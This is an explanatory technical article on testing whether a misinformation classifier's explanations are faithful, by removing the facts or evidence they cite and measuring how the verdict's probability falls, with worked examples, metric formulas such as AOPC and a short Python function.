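# Testing a misinformation classifier's explanations by removing the knowledge they cite

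## What the test measures and what it needs

A misinformation classifier is a program that reads a claim, usually a social-media post, and gives it a label such as "misleading" or "not misleading". Many of these programs also output an explanation. Suppose someone posts that a COVID-19 vaccine changes human DNA. The classifier outputs "misleading" with a probability of 0.92 and lists five facts under the label (an invented example, number included):

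1. vaccine, no effect on, DNA
2. mRNA, does not enter, cell nucleus
3. cell nucleus, contains, DNA
4. mRNA, breaks down within, days
5. COVID-19, spreads through, droplets

Apart from the droplets, these look like decent reasons, but they may not have produced the label. The label might have come from the capital letters and the phrase "what they won't tell you", with the facts attached afterwards because they share a topic with the post. A reader would see the same screen either way. One way to find out is to remove the facts, rerun the classifier, and see how far the probability of "misleading" falls.

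The verdict is the label that the classifier gives a claim. A piece of knowledge is one removable unit that an explanation cites. Here it is a fact, and in other systems it is an evidence sentence, a retrieved example or a reasoning step. A fact in the form (entity, relation, entity) is a triple, and a knowledge graph is a large linked collection of triples. The ranking is the order of importance that an explanation gives to its pieces of knowledge.

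### Where the ranking comes from

Some rankings come from attention scores, which a neural network computes while making its prediction and uses to weight each piece. Others come from attribution scores, which a separate method computes afterwards. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the main families of attribution. Some methods delete or mask one part of the input and record the change in the output. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part's numerical representation. LIME fits a simple, readable model to the classifier's behaviour around a single input, and Shapley methods average a part's contribution over many combinations of the other parts.

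An explanation can also consist of cited evidence, without scores. In the fact-checking dataset FEVER, each claim comes with source texts that support or refute it, and a system can point to the sentences that determined its verdict. An explanation can also be written reasoning, either a short justification or a chain of steps, and this form has become common as language models have taken over the task. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tune language models to detect misinformation and give their rationales.

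When a classifier explains itself in written reasoning, any removal test has to account for when the text is written. Sun distinguishes systems that predict first and then write an explanation from systems that write the explanation first and predict from it. If the explanation comes after the verdict, deleting a sentence from it cannot change the verdict, so the tester has to remove what the sentence refers to from the input instead.

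Kou, Shang, Zhang and Wang published a classifier that avoids this difficulty, *HC-COVID* (2022), in January 2022. It is old by the standards of the field and no guide to how accurate detectors are now, but its structure makes the test easy to follow. Crowd workers, people who do small tasks online, supplied the knowledge: 640 specific triples and 80 general ones. Given a claim, the network works roughly like this:

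- It encodes the claim as a list of numbers.
- It computes an attention score for each triple.
- It adds the triples to the encoded claim, each weighted by its score.
- It classifies the result as misleading or not.

The attention scores then do a second job. They rank the triples, and the ranked triples become the explanation that the user sees.

There is reason to be suspicious of that second job, because an attention score sets how much of a triple enters the sum but not what effect the triple has there. A heavily weighted triple might shift the sum in a direction that doesn't affect the verdict, while a lightly weighted one changes the verdict.

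Results for attention over words support the suspicion. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues built *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations that covers seven language datasets, including FEVER. On FEVER, they removed the highest-scoring words, in amounts from 1% to 50% of the text, and averaged the fall in the probability of the label the model had predicted. The average fall was 0.037 with attention scores, 0.034 with random scores and 0.212 with LIME, so attention was barely better than random on this measure. The models tested were of the BERT generation, and attention over separate triples may behave better than attention over words, which a network blends together before it weights them. Even so, a ranking like HC-COVID's needs to be tested.

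The same group soon moved towards natural-language explanations with *Crowd, Expert & AI* (2022), which describes a system that explains misleading COVID-19 posts. But knowledge graphs are still used. *KGAlign* (2025), a fake-news detector that combines images and text, retrieves entities from a graph and selects the relevant ones before it classifies.

### Faithful and convincing are different properties

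The removal test depends on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier relied on. Plausibility is how convincing or reasonable the explanation seems to people, and an explanation can have either quality without the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility without faithfulness is a separate text generator that learns from explanations people have written. If it were attached to the vaccine classifier, it would produce a sensible paragraph about mRNA and the cell nucleus, because that is what people write about such posts. Its training doesn't tie the paragraph to the computation that produced "misleading", so it would write much the same paragraph if the classifier had only counted exclamation marks.

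Suppose the classifier does count exclamation marks, and its explanation lists them. That explanation is faithful, but no reader would accept it as a reason to call a medical claim misleading. It is still the more useful of the two explanations for anyone who has to fix the classifier. DeYoung and colleagues' results on movie reviews show a milder version of this mismatch. They compared each ranking with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, attention scored 0.417, LIME 0.280 and a random ranking 0.259. Yet removing LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence by 0.187, against 0.129 for attention's, so the model depended more on the words that LIME picked. LIME has some advantage in this test, because it also builds its scores by perturbing the input and watching the output.

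The reasons that people and language models give for a choice can differ from what caused it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites findings from cognitive science that people give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly manipulated.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts world events from news articles. They removed articles from the prompt and compared the change in the forecast with the change in the written reasoning. In 23% of the removals that had a high impact on the forecast, the reasoning did not change to match, so someone who read only the reasoning would have had no sign that the article mattered. The model did much better when they planted fabricated evidence instead. Its reasoning did not reveal the influence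 of that evidence in only 2.9% of cases.

Written explanations do carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which several language models had to predict how another model would answer altered versions of a question. Without that model's explanation, they too often predicted that its answer would change when it did not. Seeing the explanation roughly halved this error and raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points for the strongest predictors and by 11 to 12 for smaller open-source ones. Explanations of this kind seem to be partly faithful, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view. They argue that every explanation loses something by simplifying, and that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is instead of asking for a yes or no.

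A faithful explanation doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can make a wrong prediction and accurately explain how it reached it. They worry more about convincing explanations that hide the real basis of a prediction, because these make errors harder for users to catch.

### The reasoning behind removal

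Nobody can read a large network's reasons directly from its internals, so tests of faithfulness are indirect. The removal test assumes that if the classifier relied on a piece of knowledge, removing that piece should change the output. Rankings can be tested this way because they imply that some pieces matter more than others.

*Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) gives an example of a good result from software testing. It describes a model that predicts whether a test will pass or fail and ranks program statements with a gradient-based attribution method. On 300 cases the model had labelled as failures, removing the three top-ranked statements lowered its confidence by 0.36 on average, while removing three random statements lowered it by 0.03. The label flipped in 52% of cases after the targeted removal and in 6% after the random one. Keeping only the top-ranked statements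 preserved most of the model's confidence. This pattern would be hard to explain if the ranking had nothing to do with the prediction.

If removing the cited knowledge does not change the output, the natural conclusion is that the explanation named the wrong cause, and Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that conclusion. They also point out that a language model may ignore its input and answer from what it learned in training. The cited fact can then be true and relevant, and the model may even have learned it, but the copy in the input did not affect the output. The test can also mislead if another piece of the input repeats the removed content, or if the removal garbles the input and so changes the output for reasons unrelated to the missing fact.

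### Three questions that people mix up

An evaluation can test whether the classifier used a given piece of knowledge, whether the knowledge raises accuracy, or whether the explanation convinces a reader. Published evaluations often test one of these and draw conclusions about another.

The test checks whether the classifier used a piece of knowledge to reach a single verdict. For the DNA post, you remove "vaccine, no effect on, DNA", leave everything else unchanged, and see how the probability of "misleading" changes. The test doesn't use the correct label. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on this because explanations of wrong verdicts need testing as much as explanations of right ones. Suppose a careless worker had entered the triple "vaccine, alters, DNA" and the classifier therefore passed the post as "not misleading". Removing that triple would greatly lower the probability of "not misleading",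 so the explanation that cited it would be faithful, even though the triple is false and the verdict wrong.

Measuring whether knowledge raises accuracy does require correct labels, and it requires them for a whole dataset. The usual method is component ablation, in which researchers remove a whole part of the system, or a whole kind of knowledge, and count how many verdicts are still right. Kou and colleagues ran such an ablation on HC-COVID. A graph can raise accuracy over thousands of posts and still contribute nothing to the verdict on this post, whose wording might have been enough. Knowledge can also contribute to a verdict and make it worse, as the false triple did.

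A fall in the probability of the original verdict and a fall in accuracy are different quantities, and you can infer little about one from a large value of the other. People probably confuse them because both are measured by removing something and looking at what changes. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the result. The two quantities differ in the behaviour they measure. The extended version of the paper, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), separates methods that track an individual prediction from methods that track the model's loss, meaning its error against the true labels, on one input or across the dataset.

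Kou and colleagues asked crowd workers whether explanations were convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such judgments cannot show whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning, since anyone who could already see how the model reasons would not need the explanation. A measured benefit to users doesn't show faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Sun calls this kind of benefit utility and treats it as a separate property to measure.

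### What you need, and the order of work

The test needs pieces of knowledge you can remove one at a time, a ranking of those pieces, and a classifier you can run repeatedly on reduced inputs without retraining it. It also works much better with probabilities than with labels alone. A drop in probability from 0.92 to 0.60 would be a substantial effect, but someone who sees only the label would record no change. HC-COVID suits the test well because its triples enter the network separately and its attention scores provide the ranking.

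The steps, in order:

1. Check that the classifier's output depends on the supplied knowledge at all. If it doesn't, there is no point in testing the order of the pieces.
2. Run the classifier on the complete input. Record the verdict, its probability and the ranking.
3. Decide how to remove a piece (delete it, mask it or put something neutral in its place). The aim is to avoid creating an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those the classifier was trained on.
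4. Look for pieces that repeat or depend on one another, and decide whether to remove them together. In the vaccine example, "mRNA, does not enter, cell nucleus" says little about DNA without "cell nucleus, contains, DNA".
5. Remove the top piece, then the top two, and so on up to some number K. After each removal, record the probability of the original verdict, even if another label has overtaken it.
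6. Average the drops over those K steps to get the cumulative loss. The drop after removing all the cited pieces is the comprehensiveness of the explanation, and higher is better.
7. Run the reverse check. Keep only the cited pieces and record the drop, which is the explanation's sufficiency; lower is better.
8. Repeat the removals in random order to get a random-order baseline, and compare the cumulative loss with it.
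9. Do all of this for many claims, including claims that the classifier got wrong.

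## Check first whether the classifier uses the knowledge

If you skip this check and find that removing the cited facts barely changes the prediction, you can't tell why from the removal scores alone. For example, removing "vaccine, no effect on, DNA" from the explanation of the DNA post might lower the probability of "misleading" only from 0.92 to 0.91, with the other four facts mattering just as little (invented numbers). The ranking may be bad, and the classifier relied on triples that the explanation left out. Or the classifier may have ignored the graph and reacted to the capital letters, in which case no ranking of facts could have scored well. The relevance of the facts doesn't help you decide between these explanations, since any search of the graph for "vaccine" and "DNA" would return them.

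### Four runs

Run the classifier over a labelled test set with four kinds of input: the claim alone, the knowledge alone, the claim with its own knowledge, and the claim with knowledge that belongs to another claim. Then compare the accuracies. Here are invented results for three classifiers, on a test set in which half the claims are misleading:

| Input | Ignores the knowledge | Compares claim and knowledge | Ignores the claim |
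|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 88% | 61% | 50% |
| Knowledge only | 50% | 54% | 86% |
| Claim with its own knowledge | 88% | 90% | 87% |
| Claim with another claim's knowledge | 88% | 58% | 50% |

All three classifiers look equally good in the usual evaluation, which covers only the third row. You can identify the one that ignores the knowledge from the last row, where it does just as well with facts about something else.

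The classifier that ignores the claim is harder to detect, and only the knowledge-only run can reveal it. If a web search for a false claim tends to return debunking articles, the word "hoax" in the results might be enough for the classifier to get the label right. It would do well in a removal test, since taking the debunking articles away would change its verdict, and an explanation that cited them would be faithful. But a reader would wrongly assume that the classifier had compared the articles with the post.

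Real classifiers will mostly fall somewhere between these columns. A few details affect how far you can trust the result:

- A classifier that has always received knowledge may behave oddly when it gets none, so a fall in the claim-only run is weak evidence by itself. Borrowed knowledge at least keeps the input normal in form.
- Knowledge from a random claim is an easy test, because a classifier might only notice that the topic is wrong. A harder version uses evidence on the same topic that points the other way. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes a dataset built for this, VitaminC, which pairs a claim with two similarly worded pieces of evidence, one supporting it and one contradicting it.
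- Accuracy can stay level while individual verdicts change in both directions, so record the verdicts and their probabilities as well.

Researchers often train a separate model on claims alone instead of rerunning the finished classifier. This measures how well wording predicts the labels in a particular dataset. A high score means training could have rewarded a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with whether the claim is true. It doesn't show that your classifier uses the shortcut, so you still need to rerun the classifier itself.

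### Early evidence from fact-checking datasets

FEVER was an early example of a dataset whose labels a model could often predict from the claims alone. People wrote the claims for the dataset, and such writing leaves patterns. If annotators often make a sentence false by inserting "not", for instance, a model can learn to associate "not" with false claims. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a language model of that period, reached 79.09% accuracy on FEVER's "supported" and "refuted" claims without evidence and 92.24% with it. When the third label, "not enough information", was included, accuracy was 61.50% without evidence and 88.93% with it. On two other datasets, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, the model trained on claims alone did better than the one that also had the accompanying text.

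The FEVER figures still look fairly healthy, because evidence adds 13 points even in the easier version. Schuster and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, showed why that isn't enough. They built a test set on which the wording of a claim carries no information about its label. An invented example shows how it works:

- Claim A: "The bridge opened in 1932." Claim B: "The bridge opened in 1940."
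- Evidence A gives 1932 as the opening year. Evidence B gives 1940.

The two claims and two pieces of evidence make four pairs. Evidence A supports claim A and refutes claim B, and evidence B does the reverse. Each claim and each piece of evidence therefore appears in one "supports" pair and one "refutes" pair. A classifier that uses only the claim or only the evidence gets half the pairs right, whatever shortcut it has learned.

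Models trained on FEVER did much worse on these symmetric pairs. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports that BERT scored 85.61% on FEVER's ordinary development set and 55.13% on the symmetric one. Some of that drop may have occurred because the new sentences were unfamiliar, but 55% is close to what a model would score without comparing the claim with the evidence.

A change in training partly fixed the problem. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) describes a method that trains a claim-only model alongside the main one and combines their predictions during training, so that the main model gains little from learning what the claim-only model already gets right. This raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric set by 9.8 points, to about 66%.

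Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, found the opposite failure when they compared the importance of claims and evidence on political fact-checking datasets. The best results most often came from the evidence alone, and adding the claim made a negligible difference or made them worse. This is surprising, since nobody can judge whether evidence refutes a claim without knowing the claim.

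A follow-up with the same main title, *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2022), offers an explanation. These systems search the web for the claim and use the top results as evidence. The follow-up concludes that the models detect features of the results that are typical of fake news, instead of checking whether the results support the claim. It also notes that a search for a ridiculous claim can return pages that look reasonable to anyone who doesn't see the claim.

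All of these models are old, but the datasets and the search step are still in use, and a newer model trained on the same data could learn the same shortcuts.

### Shortcuts in the wording

You can't tell from a high claim-only score which cues the classifier picked up. In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text* (2022), Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers identified one by changing how they split their data. Their dataset labels each news article as reliable or unreliable according to its outlet. When articles from the same outlets appeared in both the training and test sets, DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, scored 91.3%. When none of the test outlets appeared in the training set, it scored 75.4%. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, fell from 83.8% to 74.5%, so both models had partly learned to recognise outlets.

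They then checked whether SHAP, a popular attribution method based on Shapley values, would reveal this. Logistic regression gives each word or phrase a fixed weight, so they could read the weights directly. The 50 features with the largest weights included names such as "breitbart", "cnn" and "ap". SHAP's top 50 included almost none of these features and contained words like "the", "in" and "and". The comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP because they averaged its scores over all articles, which favours common words over rare words with large weights. Still, anyone who relied on that SHAP list would have missed the shortcut.

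In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested more aggressively for reliance on shortcuts, using seven detectors and 16 datasets. They had a language model rewrite real and false items in different styles, for example in simple or complex words. In the training data, they paired one style with misinformation and the other with real news. They reversed the pairing in the test data, so a detector that relied on style would be wrong nearly every time.

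The accuracy of DeBERTa, another language model from the BERT family, averaged 80.2% under normal conditions and 6.4% after the word-choice manipulation. Three detectors with built-in protection against bias also fell to between 6.8% and 16.1%. The manipulation doesn't seem to have changed which items were true, since human judges still classified 91.2% of them correctly. Training DeBERTa to detect misinformation on data with manipulated sentiment also made it better at ordinary sentiment classification, so it had learned to detect tone.

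Wan and colleagues made the link between style and label much stronger than it usually is, so these numbers show how readily a trained detector takes a strong shortcut when the data contain one, not how much detectors rely on shortcuts in normal use. When they had the model imitate authors of different ages or genders, which it did badly, accuracy fell by only a few points.

Accuracy barely changed for the two detectors that prompted a language model. Llama 3 went from 58.8% to 56.9% and a Mistral model from 53.9% to 54.3%. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that language models can capture deeper meaning. I doubt the design can show this, because neither model was trained on the manipulated data, so they had no chance to learn its shortcuts, and their accuracy was already poor. The experiment also concerns shortcuts in the text and doesn't test whether a detector uses supplied evidence.

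### How much verifiers use their evidence

Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, looked at evidence directly. They studied verifiers, the part of a fact-checking system that takes a claim and its evidence and outputs a verdict. They kept each claim fixed, ran the verifier on many different subsets of its evidence, and used SHAP and LIME to split the output into parts:

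$$\text{prediction} \approx \text{baseline} + \text{contribution of evidence}_1 + \dots + \text{contribution of evidence}_n$$

The baseline is the part of the classifier's score that the pieces of evidence don't account for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the DNA post had a baseline of 0.85 and its five facts together added 0.07. The classifier would have been almost as sure without the facts.

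They applied this to four datasets, to which they had added irrelevant evidence. The results differed by verifier and by label:

- RoBERTa, on a two-label version of the Wikipedia-based dataset FEVEROUS, relied mostly on useful evidence when it answered "refutes". When it answered "supports", only the baseline clearly differed from zero. It may have been treating "supports" as the default when it found nothing against the claim.
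- On AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims and evidence from the web, the baseline dominated for RoBERTa whatever the label. The same was true of GFCE, a verifier that learns to produce verdicts and explanations together.
- Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from 2024 that they prompted without further training, seemed to make substantial use of the evidence. They could afford only 100 runs per explanation for this model, against 500 for the others, and they treat its results as qualitative.

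Trusting displayed evidence is particularly hard to justify with GFCE. It has a built-in explainer, but the average contribution of even its most influential piece of evidence never exceeded 0.2 for "supports" or "refutes" on any dataset.

A large baseline doesn't prove that the verifier decided from the claim. Bussotti and colleagues warn that the baseline also includes the model's default tendencies, such as answering "supports" 70% of the time regardless of input. Running the verifier with neither claim nor evidence would help separate these tendencies from the claim's effect. They also compare the baseline with the average contribution of a useful piece of evidence rather than the total, which makes the evidence look weaker when a claim has several useful pieces.

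A classifier can also use evidence without using it sensibly. When RoBERTa and GFCE predicted "not enough information" on AVeriTeC, a single piece of evidence often had a large influence on that prediction. It is odd for extra information to lead a model to this label. The researchers think this probably happened because the training data contained few examples of it.

The study also included GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had to name the evidence behind their verdicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated useful from irrelevant evidence more accurately than any other method on four of the five dataset versions. This shows that it could recognise relevant evidence, but nobody checked whether the evidence it named had affected its verdicts, because running hundreds of evidence subsets through a paid interface was impractical. The four runs described above need far fewer queries and would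 be feasible for such models.

### BiMind's measure of what knowledge adds

Some detectors come with their own measure of how much knowledge contributes. *BiMind* (Zhang, Vraga and colleagues, April 2026) proposes one called Value-of-eXperience, or VoX. BiMind has two output layers, called heads. The content head predicts from the text. For the knowledge head, the system finds the three most similar items in its memory, averages their numerical representations, and uses the average to rescale and shift the representation of the text. A gate then mixes the two predictions into a final verdict.

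VoX compares the heads' logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each label before it converts them into probabilities:

$$\text{VoX}(x) = z_E[y] - z_0[y]$$

Here *y* is the correct label for item *x*, *z_E* is the knowledge head's logit and *z_0* is the content head's. A positive value is supposed to mean that knowledge raised the model's confidence in the correct label. These are the results:

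| Dataset | Content head accuracy | Knowledge head accuracy | Mean VoX | Items with positive VoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM COVID | 81.70% | 90.45% | +0.97 | 83.29% |
| ReCOVery | 85.22% | 87.19% | +0.47 | 84.24% |
| MC Fake | 86.50% | 87.35% | −0.08 | 39.91% |
| LIAR | 59.90% | 57.70% | +0.07 | 60.56% |

VoX and accuracy agree on the two COVID-19 datasets, MM COVID and ReCOVery. They disagree on MC Fake, where the knowledge head is more accurate but VoX is negative, and on LIAR, where it is less accurate but VoX is positive.

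One possible reason is that a single logit means little without the others. Suppose the content head gives the correct label 2.0 and the wrong label 0.5, while the knowledge head gives them 2.5 and 2.0 (invented numbers). VoX is +0.5, but the probability of the correct label falls from 0.82 to 0.62 because the wrong label's logit rose by more. Comparing the gap between the two logits across the heads would avoid this. Zhang and colleagues report that VoX correlates with the change in that gap at 0.54, so the two measures are related but far from interchangeable.

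A more basic problem with using VoX as a removal test is that it compares two predictors. The heads have separate weights, and training teaches the content head to predict without knowledge. A removal test would replace the knowledge head's retrieved items with something neutral and measure how that head's output changed. The gate weights don't show whether the classifier uses the knowledge either. On ReCOVery, the gate gave the content head an average weight of only 0.04, but the knowledge head also receives the text and could have made most of its predictions from that.

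BiMind's memory consists of its training items, so what the paper calls external knowledge is other posts and articles from the same dataset. A neighbour from this memory might give the model evidence that similar posts exist, but it is not an independent fact that could refute the claim.

An experiment in the paper's appendix is similar to the run with borrowed knowledge. Zhang and colleagues wanted to rule out leakage, meaning test answers reaching the model through its memory, so they tried three different memories. Accuracy was 90.15% with a memory without near-duplicates, 90.64% with one made from Wikipedia, and 90.15% with one that included the test items. But the accuracy of a simple nearest-neighbour method rose from 78.82% to 89.66% when it could retrieve the test items.

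They conclude that BiMind doesn't exploit leaked answers, which seems right. But BiMind could get the same numbers if it made little use of whatever it retrieved. Removing the retrieval component lowered accuracy on ReCOVery from 0.897 to 0.847, which suggests that BiMind does use the retrieved content. However, that drop is about ten articles in a test set of roughly 200, and an extra component can help a network for reasons other than the content it supplies. Running the same trained model with neighbours from unrelated items, and recording each verdict, would show more clearly whether BiMind uses what it retrieves.

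### Why an ablation can't stand in for the check

HC-COVID's component ablation has a similar gap. When Kou and colleagues removed the general facts from its knowledge graph, its F1 score on CONSTRAINT, a dataset of COVID-19 posts, fell from 0.938 to 0.896, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are misleading with the share of misleading posts that the classifier flags. The drop is decent evidence that the general facts helped on the dataset as a whole.

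This result is much weaker evidence about the explanations, even though they cite facts from the same graph. The classifier got most posts right without any general facts, with an F1 of 0.896, and on many of those posts the full system may have displayed a general fact near the top of its explanation.

A net change also doesn't show what happened to individual posts. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 posts, using accuracy for simplicity, suppose that removing the general facts reduces the number of correct verdicts by 42. This could happen because 42 verdicts went from right to wrong and the other 958 stayed the same, or because 130 went from right to wrong and 88 from wrong to right. The ablation score is the same in both cases, but the general facts influenced far more verdicts in the second. The score also doesn't show whether the DNA post was affected, or whether the fact at the top of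 its explanation mattered more than the one at the bottom.

For the DNA post, you would keep the trained network unchanged, replace the supplied facts with facts about something else, and check the probability of "misleading". If it goes from 0.92 to 0.91, the supplied facts have almost no effect to explain, and any removal score for that post needs correcting for weak reliance before you conclude that the ranking is wrong. If it falls to 0.60, the facts made a difference, and it is worth removing them one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

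## Remove the pieces in order and compute the loss

Once you know that a classifier uses its facts, you can test the order in which its explanation ranks them. Suppose another classifier gives the DNA post a 0.90 probability of being "misleading" and cites the same five facts in the same order. Removing them one after another, from the top down, might give these results (invented numbers, here and wherever the example returns):

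| Facts removed | Probability of "misleading" | Drop from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The cumulative loss is the average of the five drops, which is 0.43. If *p₀* is the probability of the verdict on the full input and *pₖ* is its probability after you remove the top *k* pieces, the formula is:

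$$\text{cumulative loss} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_0 - p_k)$$

"Loss" here means lost confidence in the verdict. "Cumulative loss" is more a description than an established name, and papers that report this kind of average often call it the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

The calculation takes a few lines of Python:

```
def cumulative_loss(classify, claim, facts, K):
    full = classify(claim, facts)
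    verdict = max(full, key=full.get)
    drops = []
    for k in range(1, K + 1):
        reduced = classify(claim, facts[k:])
        drops.append(full[verdict] - reduced[verdict])
    return sum(drops) / K
```

Here `classify` returns the probability of each label, and `facts` lists the facts, top-ranked first. A claim with five facts takes six runs, so testing 1,000 such claims takes 6,000 runs.

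The function sets the verdict once, from the full input, and records the probability of that label after each removal. Recording whichever label's probability is highest at each step would be a mistake. In the example, "not misleading" overtakes "misleading" at the third removal and reaches 0.70 by the fifth, so this method would give drops of 0.10, 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and a score of 0.25 instead of 0.43.

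The ranking also has to stay fixed as you remove pieces. Attention scores change when the input changes, so a classifier that uses them as explanations will produce a new ranking after each removal. If you follow the new rankings, you test a series of explanations, of which the user saw only the first.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and order

The last drop in the table, 0.60, is the comprehensiveness of the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues define it alongside sufficiency in ERASER:

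$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{verdict} \mid \text{full input}) - p(\text{verdict} \mid \text{input without the cited pieces})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{verdict} \mid \text{full input}) - p(\text{verdict} \mid \text{cited pieces only})$$

In ERASER, the pieces are words from the text, so the sufficiency run contains only the selected words. When you test supplied knowledge, the claim stays in every run.

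Comprehensiveness is the same whether the explanation puts the facts in a good order or a bad one. Suppose the explanation had listed the same five facts backwards, with the droplets at the top. Removing them in that order might give probabilities of 0.89, 0.88, 0.86, 0.72 and 0.30. Comprehensiveness would still be 0.60, because all five facts are gone at the end, but the cumulative loss would fall to 0.17.

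Part of the cumulative loss doesn't depend on the order either. When the explanation cites every fact the classifier received, the final drop is the same for every ranking, and here it adds 0.60 / 5 = 0.12 to each score. If removing a fact never raises the probability, every ranking of these five facts scores between 0.12 and 0.60.

The score also depends on how many facts you remove. For the same classifier and explanation, the average drop is 0.25 after two removals and 0.43 after five. Comparing explanations therefore requires fixing K, the number of removals, in advance. Claims with fewer than K facts need a separate rule, because a claim with two facts reaches its final drop sooner than a claim with ten.

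To measure sufficiency, you would keep the claim and the top two facts and remove the other three. In the example, the classifier's score is then 0.86, so the sufficiency of the top two is 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04. Removing the top two instead lowers the score by 0.40. The top two are therefore almost enough to sustain the verdict, and the other three cannot replace them. Sufficiency is uninformative if you keep all five facts, because the input is unchanged and the drop is zero.

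Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give conflicting results for the same ranking. On FEVER, DeYoung and colleagues also tested a ranking by gradients. Its average comprehensiveness was 0.059, better than a random ranking's 0.034, but its average sufficiency was 0.136, worse than the random ranking's 0.122. LIME did much better than random on both measures, with a sufficiency of 0.014.

Either measure can also be negative. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, LIME's average sufficiency was −0.079, so the model was on average more confident when it saw only the selected words than when it saw the whole passage. The rest of the passage may have contained evidence against the answer. The model may also behave strangely on fragments, which is a reason to be careful about how you remove pieces.

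### Several formulas share the name AOPC

DeYoung and colleagues adapted their averaged scores from a 2016 method by Samek and colleagues for image classifiers. That method ranks regions of pixels by importance and measures how the output changes as they are removed in that order. If you plot the probability against the number of pieces removed, the drops make up the area between the curve and the starting level, hence the name "area over the perturbation curve".

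ERASER's formula has a small difference from the one above:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}(p_0 - p_k)$$

|*B*| is the number of removal steps. The sum starts at *k* = 0, before anything has gone, where the drop is always zero. This adds nothing to the total but increases the divisor from five to six, so the worked example scores 0.36. Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, start the sum at 1, and their version gives 0.43.

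The difference scales every score in a paper by the same factor, so it affects comparisons between papers but not within one. If ERASER's code follows its printed formula, LIME's comprehensiveness of 0.212 on FEVER would be about 0.254 without the zero step.

ERASER also uses uneven steps, removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. It uses percentages because its datasets range from sentence pairs of about 16 tokens (words or parts of words) to medical articles of nearly 5,000. A FEVER text averages 327 tokens, so the steps remove roughly 3, 16, 33, 65 and 164 tokens. Each step has the same weight in the average, even though the last removes fifty times as much text as the first. The result is therefore closer to an average over selected steps than to a true area, and it gives higher scores to rankings that put a few decisive words at the top.

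DeYoung and colleagues also suggest a simpler option, removing a fixed amount from each text, set to the average length of the evidence that human annotators marked in that dataset. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, point out that this is awkward without human annotations, and that scores are hard to compare when the amount varies by dataset. With five facts per claim, you can avoid both problems by removing the facts one at a time.

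### Probability, log loss or flips

So far the output has been the verdict's probability, which is easy to read and always between 0 and 1. Its main weakness is that near certainty it changes little even when the odds change a lot. If the probability falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the drop is only 0.009, but the odds in favour of the verdict fall from 999:1 to 99:1. Neural networks often give probabilities this extreme. For a classifier that does, it makes sense to record the log-odds as well, which for two labels is the difference between their logits. In this example the log-odds fall by 2.3.

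Log loss is another common choice. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to a label, and the label here is the original verdict. Its rise after *k* removals is:

$$-\ln p_k - (-\ln p_0) = \ln\frac{p_0}{p_k}$$

In the worked example, the rises are 0.12, 0.59, 0.81, 0.94 and 1.10, with a mean of 0.71. Wang and colleagues use the same difference in log probabilities to measure how much each kind of reasoning step contributes to a verdict, but they remove each kind separately rather than cumulatively.

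The increase in log loss depends on the ratio of the probabilities before and after removal. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 adds 0.12, while a fall from 0.20 to 0.10 adds 0.69, although both are drops of 0.10. This can be useful if you care about how close the verdict's probability gets to zero. But log loss has no upper limit, so a single claim can dominate an average. If one verdict falls from 0.90 to 0.0001, its log loss rises by 9.1, about as much as thirteen claims like the worked example combined. Log loss is also insensitive near certainty, where a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 adds only 0.009.

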